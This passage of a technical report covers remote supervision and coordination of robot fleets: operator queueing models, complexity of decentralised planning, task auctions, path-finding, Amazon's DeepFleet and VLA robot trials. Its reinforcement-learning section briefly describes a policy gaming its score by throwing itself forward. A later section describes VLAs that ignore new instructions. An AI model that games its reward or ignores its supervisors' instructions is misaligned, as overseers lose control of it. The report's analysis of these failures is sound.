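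Let n be the number of operators, s the mean time per request, and L the workload, measured as the average number of operators that the requests would keep busy. Here L = 400/60 = 6.67. First calculate

X = (Lⁿ/n!) × n/(n − L)

The Erlang C formula then gives the probability that a request has to wait:

P(wait) = X / (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + X)

The mean wait over all requests, including those answered at once, is

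mean wait = P(wait) × s/(n − L)

With ten operators, about 17% of requests have to wait, for 36 seconds on average. The mean wait across all requests is about 6 seconds.

Waits rise steeply as the spare capacity, n − L, shrinks. With the same ten operators, the mean wait is about 35 seconds for 500 robots and about 104 seconds for 550. At 600, the workload equals the operators' total capacity and the model has no stable average wait. A manager who sees six-second waits at 400 robots could easily underestimate how much another 150 would lengthen them. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo of several operators sharing a group of robots also suggests that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

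### Splitting the operators by robot type

The model assumes that any operator can answer any robot. Suppose instead that the fleet has 200 wheeled robots and 200 drones, with separate controls and five specialists for each. The total work and staff are unchanged, but a drone may have to wait while a wheeled-robot operator sits idle. The table extends this to more types, always with 400 robots and ten operators.

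| Arrangement | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One group of ten | 17% | 6 s | 3% |
| Two groups of five | 33% | 24 s | 14% |
| Five groups of two | 53% | 96 s | 38% |
| Ten groups of one | 67% | 240 s | 56% |

With two types of robot, the mean wait is almost four times as long. Hiring one more specialist for each type brings it back to about 7 seconds, so in this example having two types requires 20% more staff.

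The company could train everybody on both types instead, but switching between unlike machines may slow people down. If each request then takes two and a half minutes, the single group's mean wait is about 44 seconds, longer than with two groups of specialists. In this example, shared training shortens the mean wait only if switching adds less than about 20 seconds per request. That might be possible for two types with similar screens and commands, but probably not for a drone and a surgical robot.

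### When all the robots need help together

The independence assumption does not hold in a common-cause failure, such as when heavy snow covers the kerbs or a power cut darkens the traffic lights, as in the San Francisco blackout.

Suppose each of the 400 robots now needs help after every ten minutes of movement. If they all kept moving, they would make 40 requests a minute, but ten operators can answer only five a minute. In the M/M/c model, the queue would grow by 35 robots a minute indefinitely.

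A real queue can't exceed the size of the fleet, because a robot that is already waiting makes no new requests. Even so, most of the robots are waiting at any given time. A robot moves for ten minutes after each answer, so five answers a minute can keep only 5 × 10 = 50 robots moving. Another ten are getting help and 340 are waiting. In each 80-minute cycle, a robot moves for ten minutes, gets help for two and waits for 68.

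The fleet gets into this state quickly. After t minutes, roughly 50 + 350e^(−t/10) robots are still moving, or about 180 after ten minutes and fewer than 70 after half an hour. Recovery is slower. If conditions return to normal but every stopped robot still needs an answer, the operators take almost two hours to clear the line.

Fan-out gives the same limit. With ten minutes of neglect time and two minutes of help, each operator can supervise six robots, so ten operators can supervise 60, including the ten they are helping. Keeping the whole fleet running would take about 67 operators, nearly seven times the normal staff, for an event that may happen once a year.

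Smaller bursts also matter. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model a centre where one car's request creates a batch of jobs. The car sends ahead a description of its situation, a computer simulates several ways the scene might develop, and a different operator chooses a path for each. The answers must come back before the car reaches the scene, so Daw and colleagues choose enough operators to keep the probability that a batch exceeds the available staff below a small target. They still find remote centres substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

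In the example of 400 robots, if requests come one at a time and nobody has to wait, the number of busy operators averages 6.7 with a standard deviation of 2.6. If the same requests come in batches of ten, the average is unchanged but the standard deviation rises to 6.1. Staffing for two standard deviations above the average takes about 12 operators in the first case and 19 in the second.

### What the models leave out

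In the formulas, an operator works as quickly in the eighth hour of a shift as in the first. If fatigue raised the time per request from two minutes to three, the workload would rise from 6.67 to 10 and the spare capacity would disappear. Measured fan-out reflects some of these human limits. For example, in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six drone pilots kept track of their fleets with five to ten drones but struggled with more.

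The calculations don't account for mistakes. With 200 requests an hour, an error rate of 1% means two wrong answers an hour. Worse, an operator who approves everything after ten seconds shortens the interaction time and the queue, so the waiting times look excellent. A company that judges its control room by waiting times alone rewards this behaviour.

False alarms also add work. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) note in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the standard fan-out metric does not account for them. If a false alarm took as long to handle as a real request, one for every two real requests would use up all the spare time of the ten operators.

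The opposite failure is a robot that needs help but doesn't request it, such as the pharmacy arm that misreads a label and keeps working. Operators can find such robots only by checking on them. The ten operators have 200 spare minutes an hour between them, enough to look at each of the 400 robots for 30 seconds. Even a fault visible in such a check would go unseen for half an hour on average. The checks would also use all the idle time that keeps waits short, unless operators could drop a check whenever a request came in.

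Finally, the models count every second of waiting equally, whether or not the robot is in a safe state. Even with a mean wait of 6 seconds, six or seven requests an hour wait more than a minute, and solving each problem takes another two minutes on average. If harm grows with the square of the wait, splitting the operators into two groups multiplies the expected harm by about 7.5, although the mean wait rises less than fourfold.

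### Which remedies change which term

| Remedy | What it changes | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More capable robots | Longer NT, so fewer requests | The remaining requests may be harder and take longer |
| A screen showing what the robot was just doing | Less switching time within IT | Operators have more to read |
| Alarms for robots in trouble | Less unnoticed waiting within WT | More false alarms |
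| More operators | Larger n | Higher wages |
| Shared controls for different robots | One group of operators instead of several | IT may rise |
| Answering urgent requests first | Shorter waits for urgent requests | Routine requests wait longer |
| Stopping only in safe places | Less harm per minute of waiting | The robot is still out of service |
| Updating a few robots at a time | Fewer simultaneous requests | Useful fixes arrive later |
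| One command for a whole group | One IT shared by many robots | A wrong command reaches them all |

On an ordinary day, cutting the average request from two minutes to one and a half lowers the mean wait for the 400 robots from 6 seconds to less than one. Doubling the time between each robot's requests lets the same ten operators supervise 800 robots with the same waits.

Shorter requests and more staff help much less when the whole fleet is in trouble. The number of robots moving is then n × NT/IT, so shortening requests to one and a half minutes raises it only from 50 to 67, and doubling the staff raises it to 100. For ten operators to keep the whole fleet going, each robot would have to work for 78 minutes between requests instead of ten. Training the robots to handle snow or dark traffic lights by themselves might achieve this, if somebody foresaw the problem.

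Group commands can help even with an unforeseen problem, because robots that stop for the same reason may need the same answer. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) points out that controlling robots individually takes effort in proportion to their number. Players of its online game avoided this by steering up to 500 simulated robots with a single signal. But *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) finds that commanding groups makes individual robots harder to observe and direct. An operator could release all 340 waiting robots with one command, including the few that had stopped for a different reason and should not have moved.

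## Why coordinating different robots is hard: theory and algorithms

Operators receive some requests because robots are in each other's way. If the robots' software can determine which robot goes first, the operator doesn't have to. Coordination means deciding which robot does which task, by what route and in what order.

### How joint choices multiply

A robot on a grid floor has five possible moves at each step, because it can go in four directions or stay put. Two robots have 25 joint moves, and ten have 5¹⁰, about 9.8 million. Looking two steps ahead squares that number, to about 95 trillion.

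A planner doesn't need to compare most of these combinations. If the ten robots work in pairs in five separate corridors, it can consider each pair separately and compare only 5 × 25 = 125 options. The difficulty comes from robots whose choices affect one another, so engineers try to keep groups of such robots small.

### Deciding with partial information

This count assumes that one planner has every robot's position. Robots that can't communicate have to act on their own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study this situation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For m robots, it consists of:

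- a set S of states, such as everybody's position
- a set of actions for each robot
- the probability P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) that the joint action a¹, …, aᵐ turns state s into s′
- a shared reward R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ)
- a set Ωⁱ of things robot i can observe, and a table O of how likely each observation is
- a number of steps T

A local policy δⁱ specifies robot i's action after every possible history of its own observations. The planner picks all the policies together in advance to maximise the expected total reward. Each robot then follows its own policy without learning what the others have observed.

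Suppose a cart and a courier robot approach a narrow corridor from opposite ends, and each can observe only "clear" or "blocked". A three-step policy specifies seven moves in all: one for the start, one for each of the two possible first observations, and one for each of the four possible sequences of two observations. With five moves available at each point, each robot has 5⁷ = 78,125 possible policies, which makes about 6 billion pairs of policies. For ten steps, each robot has roughly 10⁷¹⁵ policies.

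Bernstein and colleagues proved that problems with fewer steps than states have no fast, general shortcut that avoids searching every possibility.

| Who decides | What they observe | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | The whole state | P-complete, so solvable in polynomial time |
| One agent | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete, so probably not solvable in polynomial time |
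| Two or more agents | A different part each | NEXP-complete, so certainly not solvable in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Solving them exactly most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

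The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The floor might have 1,024 by 1,024 tiles, with rules about which types of tile may lie side by side. Each of two robots receives the coordinates of one tile and must name a type for it, without knowing which tile the other robot received. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of the whole floor. The coordinates take 40 steps to deliver, but the policy has to cover over a million tiles. Doubling the length of each side adds four steps and quadruples the number of tiles.

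So no program can quickly find the best policy for every such problem. But the theorem doesn't prove that coordinating the hospital's own carts is hard, because few real jobs resemble the tiling puzzle. The theorem is also about finding the best policy. A hospital would accept a decent one, though that may also be hard to find.

The problem can be much easier when it has special structure. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it becomes NP-complete if the robots' observations together reveal the whole state and no robot affects how another moves or what it observes. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one.

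Communication also helps, because robots that share every observation instantly can act as a single agent. The problem still grows with the number of robots, however, since "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, and ten distinct robots on a 100-cell floor can be arranged in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways.

The NEXP result holds even for two identical robots. Differences between robots add other problems in the practical tasks of dividing the work and finding routes.

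### Dividing up the tasks

Gerkey and Matarić's *A Formal Analysis and Taxonomy of Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2004) sorts allocation problems by three questions.

| Question | Simpler case | Harder case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many tasks can a robot do at once? | A cart carries one load | A cart carries linen while mapping the corridor |
| How many robots does a task need? | One cart delivers a tray | Two carts move a bed together |
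| What does the planner assign? | One task per robot, now | A schedule for the whole shift |

When all three answers are the simpler ones, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment in time proportional to the cube of the number of robots. For 1,000 robots, that is around a billion elementary steps, which takes seconds. Most other combinations are NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

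An auction is another way to divide the work. The table gives the minutes that three hospital robots would need for three tasks.

| Robot | Linen to the wards | Medicine to the theatre | Sample to the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart | 12 | 6 | 30 |
| Courier | 25, in several trips | 7 | 16 |
| Drone | Cannot | Cannot | 5 |

The simplest auction offers tasks one at a time to the robots still free. If medicine comes first, the cart wins it with a bid of 6. The courier is then the only robot left that can move the linen, which takes it 25 minutes, and the drone takes the sample. The total is 36 robot-minutes. If linen comes first, the cart wins it, the courier takes the medicine, and the total is 24. The first order takes longer because it uses the cart, the only robot good at linen, for a job the courier does almost as well.

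Giving each task a price, starting at zero, makes the order in which robots choose matter less. Each robot chooses the task with the lowest sum of time and price, then raises that task's price by the difference between the robot's lowest and second-lowest sums, plus a small increment, here 0.1.

1. The cart compares medicine at 6 with linen at 12. It takes the medicine and raises its price to 6.1.
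2. For the courier, medicine now costs 7 + 6.1 = 13.1 and the sample costs 16. It takes the medicine from the cart and raises the price to 9.1.
3. For the cart, medicine would now cost 15.1, so it takes the linen at 12.
4. The drone takes the sample.

This reaches the total of 24 even though the cart began with the wrong task. Dimitri Bertsekas, who devised the method, showed that it always finds the lowest total if the times are whole numbers and the increment is small enough (below a third for three robots).

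Auctions suit mixed fleets because a robot has to report only a few numbers. The other robots don't need to know how a drone estimates its flight time. But the bids must be in the same units and reasonably accurate. If the cart's software ignores the wait for the lift, the cart will keep winning tasks and finishing them late. Bidding on each task separately also works poorly when tasks depend on each other, as when a cart supplies an arm that loads a drone.

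### Finding paths without collisions

Once each robot has a task, it needs a route. In multi-agent path-finding, each robot either waits or moves to a neighbouring point on a graph at each step. The points might be the cells of a floor. Two robots may not occupy the same point at once or swap places along the same edge. The planner may minimise the sum of all travel times or the makespan, which is the time until the last robot arrives. *A Summary of Adaptation of Techniques from Search-based Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2018) gives an example in which no plan minimises both.

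Finding the best plan is hard even on simple floor layouts. *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs* (Yu, 2015) proved that the problem is NP-complete for four common objectives on graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines. *Refined Hardness of Distance-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Geft and Halperin, 2022) showed that minimising total distance is NP-hard on two-dimensional grids, a common model of warehouses.

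Conflict-based search, a standard exact method, can require a lot of computation because of how it resolves collisions. It plans each robot's shortest route as if the others weren't there, then looks for a collision. If robots A and B would both enter a cell at step 7, it creates two versions of the problem, one forbidding A from that cell at step 7 and one forbidding B. It replans in each version and checks for collisions again. Every collision can double the number of versions, so 30 collisions can produce about a billion versions.

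Finding a plan, even an inefficient one, takes only polynomial time if robots can travel both ways along every edge. With one-way aisles, even deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard in general, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs* (2019). Yu still recommends separating opposing traffic, as highways do, because it reduces conflicts. A designer can avoid the hard cases by choosing a one-way layout with enough loops and free space.

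Approximate planners find a plan faster, but it may not be the best one. In prioritised planning, the software ranks the robots and plans their paths one at a time, treating the robots already planned as moving obstacles. This can fail if a high-ranked robot parks at the mouth of a corridor and blocks another robot behind it.

Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) plans one step at a time. In order of priority, each robot picks the unclaimed neighbouring cell closest to its goal. If another robot is standing in that cell, that robot inherits the first one's priority and has to move. If it can't, the first robot tries a different cell. With ten robots, PIBT considers around 50 individual moves instead of 9.8 million joint ones.

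PIBT can still get stuck, so a method called LaCAM adds a search over arrangements of the whole fleet. It expands one arrangement at a time, depth first, and records those it has visited (*Solving Multi-Agent Sokoban via LaCAM*, 2026). PIBT supplies a likely next arrangement, and LaCAM tries others by adding constraints, such as "robot 4 must wait". The baseline warehouse planner in *Late Autumn* (2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm to assign robots to pickup and drop-off cells, then LaCAM and PIBT to move them. Jiang, Wang and colleagues simulated fleets of 10,000 robots with a learned planner (*Deploying Ten Thousand Robots*, 2025).

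Real vehicles are harder to coordinate than idealised robots on a grid because they take time to accelerate, brake and turn. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) tested planners on vehicles with these dynamics. Prioritised planning and a related repair method typically succeeded with about 50 to 100 vehicles, while LaCAM with PIBT solved many more cases in the same time. LaCAM's routes were usually less efficient, though, and it often failed on a map with long corridors one vehicle wide. It solved every case on a similar map with corridors two vehicles wide, so widening aisles may help a warehouse more than a better algorithm would.

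### Central planning, local rules and mixtures

The planners above can run on one central computer. Robots can also coordinate by following rules that use only nearby information, or an operator can combine the two approaches. The message counts below assume a fleet of 1,000 robots with six neighbours each.

| | Central planner | Local rules | Mixed design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication | 1,000 reports to the centre per update, and 1,000 commands back | About 6,000 short-range messages per update | Occasional messages to the centre, frequent ones to neighbours |
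| Delay | Network round trip plus planning time | Very short for nearby robots, longer across the fleet | Short for collisions, longer for new tasks |
| One robot loses its link | It stops after its last approved move, and others go round it | It continues with its own sensors and old information | It avoids collisions and finishes its last task |
| The centre fails | The whole fleet stops | There is no centre to fail | Robots continue until they need new tasks |

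Central planning uses the best information and is easy to change, because an engineer updates one program. But every robot depends on one computer and one network. Local rules, like those of a swarm, avoid this dependence but can have surprising results. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) explores whether large AI models could write these rules.

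A central planner may not be an option underground, because rock blocks radio. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes a fleet of wheeled robots, tracked robots and drones that explored tunnels and buildings in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each robot chose its own goals without a central planner, and shared maps and candidate goals whenever it was in range. Ground robots also dropped radio beacons, for example at junctions or when they lost contact. The beacons stored information and passed it to the next robot that came by.

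The team had to limit how much data the robots sent. Sending a robot's whole map every ten seconds would have taken about 360 megabytes in a typical one-hour mission, although the final map was only about two megabytes, so the robots sent only the newest section. A robot that lost contact could keep exploring, at the risk of covering ground that another had already searched. Continuing without contact is acceptable in an empty mine, but not for two drones assigned to the same landing pad, because they could collide.

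In a mixed design, a central program might assign tasks and corridors while each robot handles its own braking. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that a layered system of this general kind, made by the authors' own company, coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Simulations provide little evidence of how such a design copes with real radio failures.

### What unlike bodies add

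Identical robots give a planner some freedom. If any of ten carts can collect any of ten trolleys, the planner can swap two carts' goals when their paths cross. Yu and LaValle showed that, for interchangeable robots, a fast calculation borrowed from the study of flow through pipes finds the plan with the shortest makespan, which is the time until the last robot finishes. Many swaps become impossible when the robots have different abilities. Even for interchangeable robots, *Goal Staying Makes Sum-of-Costs Anonymous Multi-Agent Path Finding NP-Hard* (2026) finds that minimising the sum of the robots' finishing times is hard if each robot stays where it finishes.

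Differences in speed matter most where robots can't overtake. A courier travelling at 2 m/s crosses a 60 m corridor in 30 seconds, but it needs two minutes if it is stuck behind a bed mover travelling at 0.5 m/s. Size also matters, because a bed mover may fill four cells and block a junction that two couriers could share. Researchers are still adapting fast planners to fleets with mixed speeds and sizes. *Planning over MAPF Agent Dependencies via Multi-Dependency PIBT* (2026) cites a workshop paper from the same year that extends PIBT to such fleets.

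Robots' maps also differ. In the underground contest, the ground robots and drones built different kinds of map because the drones needed to know their clearance in every direction. Each robot also estimated its own position. If the errors in two robots' estimates differ by half a metre, their maps may show the same doorway in different places, and a meeting point that is free on one robot's map may be inside a wall on the other's.

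Finally, the machines have to exchange messages. One maker may use "paused" to mean that a cart is waiting for traffic, while another uses it to mean that somebody has pressed the stop button. Connecting every pair of systems from six makers would take 15 translators, but with a common format it would take only six, one for each maker.

VDA 5050, a standard from the German automotive and machinery industries, defines such a format for driverless transport vehicles. A central controller sends each vehicle a route of points and the connections between them. The first part of the route, called the base, is approved for travel, while the rest, the horizon, is only a forecast. The vehicle reports its position, battery level and errors. If it loses contact with the controller, it drives to the last approved point and stops. The controller can limit the damage from lost contact by approving only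 short stretches that end where a stopped vehicle does no harm. The standard leaves the planning to the controller, and it doesn't cover drones or robot arms.

Open-RMF, an open-source project that grew out of work on hospital robots in Singapore, coordinates fleets that already have their own controllers. Each fleet connects through an adapter, which publishes the fleet's planned routes to a shared schedule. When two routes conflict, the adapters negotiate a change. Fleets can also bid for tasks, and robots can request lifts and doors.

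How well robots from different makers can be coordinated depends on how much control each maker permits. Some fleets accept new routes, others can only be paused and resumed, and some only report where their robots are. Open-RMF's documentation allows at most one report-only fleet in a shared space, because two such fleets could not avoid each other. Coordination therefore requires permission to tell at least one of the robots in a conflict to move, as well as a common message format.

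### Amazon's warehouses

Companies coordinate robots every day, which is the best reason to doubt that coordination is a serious obstacle. Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025, but its robots are spread across more than 300 facilities, so it doesn't have to coordinate them all together. The average is at most about 3,300 robots per building, including machines that barely interact, which is still far more than the exact methods can handle.

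*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes four neural networks trained to predict how these robots move, using records of the robots' positions, goals and interactions. The largest training set contained about 5 million robot-hours. The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors left out of training. Each model received recent movements and predicted the next 60 seconds.

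| Model | What it uses | Parameters | Average position error | Congestion error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot-centric | Each robot's nearest neighbours and surroundings | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot plus the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The floor as a picture | 900 million | 25.0 m | 187% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of linked cells | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

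The position error allows for differences in timing, so a robot that takes the right route a little late counts as nearly correct. Congestion is the share of travel time that robots lose to delays caused by other robots. The congestion error is relative, so if robots lost 20% of their travel time, an error of 3.4% would mean a prediction of about 19.3% or 20.7%.

The two models built around local interactions did well despite being much smaller. This fits the idea that a robot's next moves depend mostly on what is near it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models also differed in size and training data, as the paper acknowledges.

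Amazon claims that DeepFleet improves the fleet's travel time by 10%. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes the 10% as a gain in efficiency but doesn't say how the company measured it. The DeepFleet paper tests the models' predictions and does not report an operational gain. The Amazon Science article says that the models can already help assign tasks and route robots, but later describes predicting congestion as their initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. In October 2026, Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* still attributed the 10% figure to Amazon.

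Amazon's older planning software was already running the warehouses, so the case against pessimism doesn't depend on the 10%. According to Amazon Science, the fleet uses all its available computing time to improve its plans, and accurately simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too many resources. So the warehouses make good approximate answers possible, but the problem is still hard to solve exactly.

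| Feature of the warehouse floor | Difficulty it removes |
| --- | --- |
| One coordinator issues the tasks and receives the robots' positions | Robots don't have to guess what others have observed |
| Robots move between fixed points on a shared map | Nobody has to reconcile different maps |
| There are far more points than robots | Robots usually have room to step aside |
| Robots have similar sizes and ways of moving | One set of traffic rules fits most of them |
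| One company owns the robots and the building | It can change a route, a program or an aisle |
| Most robots work away from people | Stopping is usually safe |

Hospitals have few of these advantages, and city streets have even fewer. Amazon is also moving towards harder settings. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* reports that one site in Louisiana uses eight robotic systems, and that the next version of Proteus, a robot that moves around employees, will travel throughout the building rather than stay at the loading dock. Amazon was still testing the new version in laboratories, with deployment in Europe expected in the first half of 2027.

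*Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented an attempt at closer coordination, a system called Blue Jay that coordinated several robot arms. According to a February 2026 update to the page, Amazon no longer uses it in operations. The update gives no reason, so the cancellation may have had nothing to do with coordination.

### Safe robots that block each other

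Four carts might meet where two narrow corridors cross, each in one of four cells that form a square. Each cart has to move clockwise into the next cell and follows the rule "enter a cell only when it is empty", so all four wait forever. This is a deadlock, a loop in which every machine waits for the next one.

No cart has malfunctioned, and a stationary cart also satisfies the safety filter described earlier because its distance from the obstacle never shrinks. The filter guarantees that nothing bad happens (safety), but not that the linen eventually arrives (liveness). Proving safety for each robot therefore doesn't prove liveness for the fleet.

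A central planner could free the four carts by moving them all forward at the same moment. It could also prevent the deadlock by requiring each cart to reserve a whole corridor before entering it, but fewer carts could then pass. In a 60 m corridor, a cart moving at 1 m/s holds the reservation for a minute, so at most 60 carts an hour can pass. At the same speed, 720 carts an hour could pass through a one-way corridor if they followed one another five metres apart.

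Even detecting a deadlock takes some cooperation when the robots come from different makers. Suppose a cart in a lift is waiting for a courier to clear the landing, and the courier is waiting for the cart to leave the lift. Both report "waiting", which is normal, so neither maker's software raises an alarm. A shared program could quickly find the deadlock by drawing an arrow from each robot to whatever is blocking it and searching for loops, but only if both makers report what their robot is waiting for.

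The two robots also need compatible ways of getting unstuck. If both back up after ten seconds and try again ten seconds later, they will meet in the same place. Random delays usually solve this. So does a rule that the robot in the lift goes first, provided both makers have adopted it. Otherwise a person has to move one of them, as can also happen when robotaxis block each other in the street. The operator first has to notice that the robots are stuck, even though neither has reported a fault, and may have permission to move only one of them.

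## Robot trials: the routes to goal-directed physical behaviour

The planning methods above assume that a robot can do the task it is given. That's usually a fair assumption for a cart on a flat floor, but less so for a pharmacy arm that has to lift a glass vial out of a rack and stand it upright in a tray. The way engineers produced the arm's behaviour affects how often it succeeds and how much a supervisor can read before it moves. Engineers have six main routes, and many robots combine two or three.

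### Hand-built perception, planning and control

An engineer can split the vial job into parts and program each one:

1. A detector finds the vial in the camera image and estimates its position, say 42 cm ahead and 10 cm to the left.
2. A planner works out which joint angles would put the gripper there, then searches for a path that misses the rack.
3. A controller drives the motors along that path and corrects errors many times a second.

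A common controller sets each motor's torque to

torque = K₁(q* − q) + K₂(v* − v)

Here q* and v* are the planned joint angle and speed, q and v are the measured ones, and K₁ and K₂ are constants that the engineer tunes. If the joint lags behind the plan, the first term pushes it forward. The second term keeps it from overshooting.

When the arm misses the vial, an engineer can usually find out which part was wrong. But a new rack or a differently shaped vial may need new programming.

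The best evidence for this route comes from warehouses. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that robots in commercial use mostly do simple tasks for which purpose-built systems already work well. These systems may also contain learned parts. Amazon's Vulcan arm stows and picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses is over 99%, and possibly 99.9%, though interviews are weaker evidence than a published count of failures. The companies have also made the job easier by keeping people out of Vulcan's work zone and having an employee bring Stretch to the right container.

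### Reinforcement learning in simulation

With reinforcement learning, the engineer writes a score instead of a motion. For a four-legged robot, the score might add a point for every metre walked and subtract points for energy used and for falling over. The controller, or policy, is a neural network with adjustable weights θ that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the weights that maximise

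J(θ) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the score at step t and γ, slightly below 1, makes later scores count a little less.

The computer runs thousands of simulated robots with the current network. It raises the probability of actions that led to a higher total reward than usual from the same state, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats. Engineers vary the simulated friction, weight and motor delay so that the network doesn't rely on exact values. They then copy the network to the real robot and test whether the behaviour still works despite the differences between simulation and reality, known as the reality gap.

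The policy learns whatever behaviour raises its score. If the penalty for falling is too small, a robot that earns points for forward distance may learn to throw itself forward.

Walking suits this route because a simulator can model legs on hard ground fairly well. Handling objects is harder to simulate, and there is less public evidence for it. Rivière and Denain describe SkildAI, a company that pretrains its models on very large numbers of simulations across many robot bodies. In a video, its robot put earphones into their charging case and corrected them when they were misaligned. The robot seemed at least three times slower than a person, though the video's changing speed made that hard to judge. SkildAI did not show it working with other objects or in other places.

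### VLAs trained on human demonstrations

To train a VLA, a person usually teleoperates the robot through the task many times while a computer records the camera images oₜ, the instruction ℓ and the person's action aₜ at each moment. The network has normally learned about pictures and words from other data already. Training now adjusts it to predict what the person did, by minimising the imitation loss

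L(θ) = −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

where π is the probability that the network gives to the person's action. An action to which it gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

The loss measures how closely the network's actions match the demonstrator's and includes no penalty for dropping the vial. If the demonstrator always hesitated before closing the gripper, the network learns to hesitate too.

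A language model produces tokens, which are items from a fixed list, so one way to make it control a robot is to represent movements as tokens. An engineer might divide each joint's range into 256 steps and assign a token to each step. For a joint with a range of 180°, a step is 0.7°, which moves the end of a 60 cm arm by about 7 mm. That is precise enough for handling a towel but coarse for fitting a vial into a tight slot.

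Many newer VLAs therefore have a separate component that generates continuous numbers. Training it to predict the average action would be a mistake. If half the demonstrators passed a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path would go through the cup. A method called flow matching avoids this. It takes a demonstrated action a and some random noise ε, mixes them as x = (1 − τ)ε + τa for a random τ between 0 and 1, and trains the network v to point from the noise to the action:

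L(θ) = average of ‖v(x, τ, o, ℓ) − (a − ε)‖²

In use, the robot starts from fresh noise and adjusts it in a few small steps, following the predicted direction. Depending on the noise, it ends up with the left-hand path or the right-hand one, and rarely with a path between them that leads to a collision. The component often generates a short sequence of commands at once, perhaps half a second's worth. A new instruction to the VLA may not take effect until the next sequence, so a stop button has to act on the motors directly.

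*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the strongest independent trial of that year, tested five VLAs on four robots between 17 September and 28 October. Its Fine-tune Track had five tasks per robot. Each VLA trained on the same 100 demonstrations of a task and then attempted it 25 times.

| Robot | Most successful VLA | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82% |
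| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 | 84% |
| Bimanual-YAM, a pair of arms | π0.5 | 94% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | None | 0% |

On the humanoid, the VLAs met between 13% and 23% of the tasks' intermediate criteria on average but never finished a task.

Average success rates don't show how widely results differed between tasks. On the Franka arm, a VLA called LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder. Another VLA, MolmoAct2, never opened the drawer but placed the marker 88% of the time. Success at one task is therefore poor evidence of how a model will do at another, even on the same arm. The evaluators also stopped two sets of trials on the paired arms for safety, one of them after a single attempt.

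A VLA's behaviour may not depend on its instruction. If every demonstration with a vial in view ended with the vial in the tray, the network can learn to put any vial in the tray, whatever the operator asks for. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tests for this in simulation by changing the nouns in the instruction, or the whole instruction, while keeping the scene identical. If the robot still does the original task, the instruction wasn't controlling its behaviour. A supervisor who plans to redirect robots by typing new instructions would want to see the results of this test first.

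### Embodied reasoning models that call a VLA

An embodied reasoning model works one level above the motors. Given the vial job, it might proceed as follows:

1. It writes a plan, such as "take the blue vial from the rack, then stand it in the tray".
2. It calls a VLA with the first step as the instruction.
3. It watches the video while the VLA moves the arm.
4. If the gripper comes up empty, it calls the VLA again. If the step looks complete, it moves on.

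SayCan, a system from 2022, chose each step by multiplying a language model's estimate of how useful a skill would be by an estimate of whether the robot could carry it out. If "pick up the vial" scores 0.7 for usefulness and 0.8 for feasibility, its combined score is 0.56, compared with 0.18 for a less useful step that scores 0.2 and 0.9.

The most prominent recent example is a pair of models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. Gemini Robotics ER 2 does the reasoning, and Gemini Robotics 2 is the vision-language-action model (VLA). All their performance figures come from Google DeepMind.

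ER 2 has to judge when a step is finished. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it put video frames into the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 20% if the bands were equally common. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment when an event happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. With that error, a robot pouring 50 ml a second would pour about 48 ml too much or too little. Google DeepMind (2026) tells users in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, not to rely on the model for safety-critical work and names healthcare and transport as examples, so the hospital could not use it to deliver medicines.

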